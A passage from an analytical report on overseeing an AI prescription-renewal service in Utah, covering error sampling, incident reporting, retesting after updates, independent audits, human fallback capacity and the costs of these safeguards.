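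### Finding errors after release

After the early stages, Doctronic's doctors will check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. If the system handles 1,000 renewals in a month and makes five serious errors, a random 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁵), and a 5% sample has about a 23% chance. Over six months at that rate, the system would make 30 serious errors. The 10% samples would almost certainly include at least one, but reviewers would see only about three on average.

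Doctors can find more errors by concentrating their reviews on risky cases. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases involve blood thinners, late requests or other known risks, and these 200 include four of the five errors. The table shows what happens if doctors still review 100 cases but take 80 from the risky group and 20 from the rest.

| | Random sample | Risk-weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of finding at least one error** | 41% | 87% |
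| **Average number of errors found** | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| **Chance if all five errors are in the "safe" group** | 41% | 12% |

The last row is the reason to keep some random sampling. A risk-weighted sample is poor at finding unexpected errors, which may be the most important to find. It can also make the system look worse than it is unless reviewers adjust for the uneven sampling. Here, each error found in the risky group represents 2.5 errors, and each one found in the rest represents 40.

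Incident reports can reveal harm that a sample misses. Under the agreement published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic must tell the state about complaints and any bad health outcome it becomes aware of. But a patient who ends up in hospital may never connect the stay with the renewal. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that there was none. A company could look for harm by messaging every patient after 30 days and, with permission, checking hospital records. It has more reason to do this if it must pay for the harm. The office has proposed lifting Doctronic's cap on claims over renewals, which is currently $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater.

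Reports are also more useful if someone grades them by risk. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes how reviewers score the risk of each disagreement between the system and a doctor. Scoring lets one dangerous renewal count for more than twenty requests for an extra form.

### Retesting after an update

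In its proposal, Doctronic expects regular updates, but it sets the review stages by number of patients. If the company replaces its model after patient 1,250, the earlier reviews will be of a system that is no longer in use.

Chatrath and colleagues tie each test result to one version of the model, its tools and the kinds of case it handled. If only the target or the cost of review changes, the operator can recalculate from saved results. A new model, new tools or a new patient group requires new runs. An operator who adjusts the cut-off after seeing the final test results also needs fresh cases, because the old ones no longer provide an independent check.

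A retest should compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose each makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, but 15 of the new version's errors are in cases the old one got right. Overall accuracy is unchanged, but doctors and pharmacists who have learned where the old version tends to fail will now be checking the wrong kinds of cases.

Retesting takes time, and a patient can be harmed while a correction waits for approval. A sensible compromise is to let a company add a hard stop immediately, since this only makes the system more cautious, but require a full retest before any change that lets the system decide more cases.

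### Independent auditors and a human fallback

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three kinds of oversight: of single outputs as they happen, of the system's performance across many cases, and of whether it follows the rules. Replacement removes most of the first kind, so more depends on the other two. Overseers need the right information, the skill to interpret it, and the authority and practical means to step in. Otherwise, Gaube and colleagues warn, oversight can create an illusion of control. In one hiring example, having two official overseers created a risk that neither would feel responsible.

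An auditor of a prescribing system should therefore choose the sample rather than accept one from the company, and should see patients' full records. Someone also has to be able to act on the findings. Utah can cancel its pilots, but that power is much less useful if patients have nowhere else to go.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a month and escalates 28% of them to doctors, the rate in Utah's early results. At ten minutes each, the escalated cases take about 467 hours, or the work of three full-time doctors. If the state switched the system off, doctors would have to review all 10,000 requests, which would take about 1,667 hours, or the work of more than ten doctors. A company with only three would leave thousands of patients waiting, so officials would be reluctant to switch off even a system they doubted. To reduce this risk, the company could arrange extra doctors in advance,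 and the state could authorise a single 30-day extension for low-risk drugs during a shutdown.

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, recommends routinely returning work to people, because pressure to be productive tends to only increase how much work teams delegate to AI. It also advises planning staff time for checking the AI's work. Having doctors occasionally handle all requests for a day would show whether the fallback works and give them some practice.

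### What would the safeguards cost?

Safeguards can also harm patients by making a service slower or more expensive. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an ordinary appointment. Suppose a safeguard prevents one serious injury in 10,000 requests, but its cost or delay makes 1% of patients, or 100 people, give up. If going without treatment seriously injures more than one of them, the safeguard does more harm than good. Missing a statin for a few weeks rarely causes serious injury. Stopping a blood thinner can cause a stroke, so it is dangerous to renew that drug either carelessly or slowly.

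The table shows the estimated cost of each safeguard for the service with 10,000 requests a month, at $10 for a doctor to check a file and $39 for a video visit. All the figures are invented except the price of the visit and the escalation rate.

| Safeguard | Cost per request |
|---|---|
| **Video visits for the 28% of requests that the system escalates** | $10.92 |
| **Monthly check of a 10% sample** | $1.00 |
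| **Independent auditor, at $120,000 a year** | $1.00 |
| **Follow-up messages and calls** | $0.50 |
| **Extra doctors on call** | $0.50 |
| **Four retests a year, each with 1,000 cases** | $0.33 |

Medical Economics reports that Doctronic's patients can have a free video visit when the system doesn't clear their request. At $39, one visit uses up the fees from almost ten $4 renewals, which gives the company a strong financial reason to escalate fewer requests.

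Cutting the audits would save little, because sampling, auditing, follow-up, extra doctors and retesting together cost $3.33 per request. Escalation accounts for most of the cost, and Utah's reviewers thought 31% of escalations were overcautious. Avoiding those would save about $3.39 per request, enough to pay for all the other safeguards. Giving the system recent test results would be a safer way to avoid them than tuning it to approve more requests, because it could then clear some patients who now need a visit and catch others whose requests only look routine.
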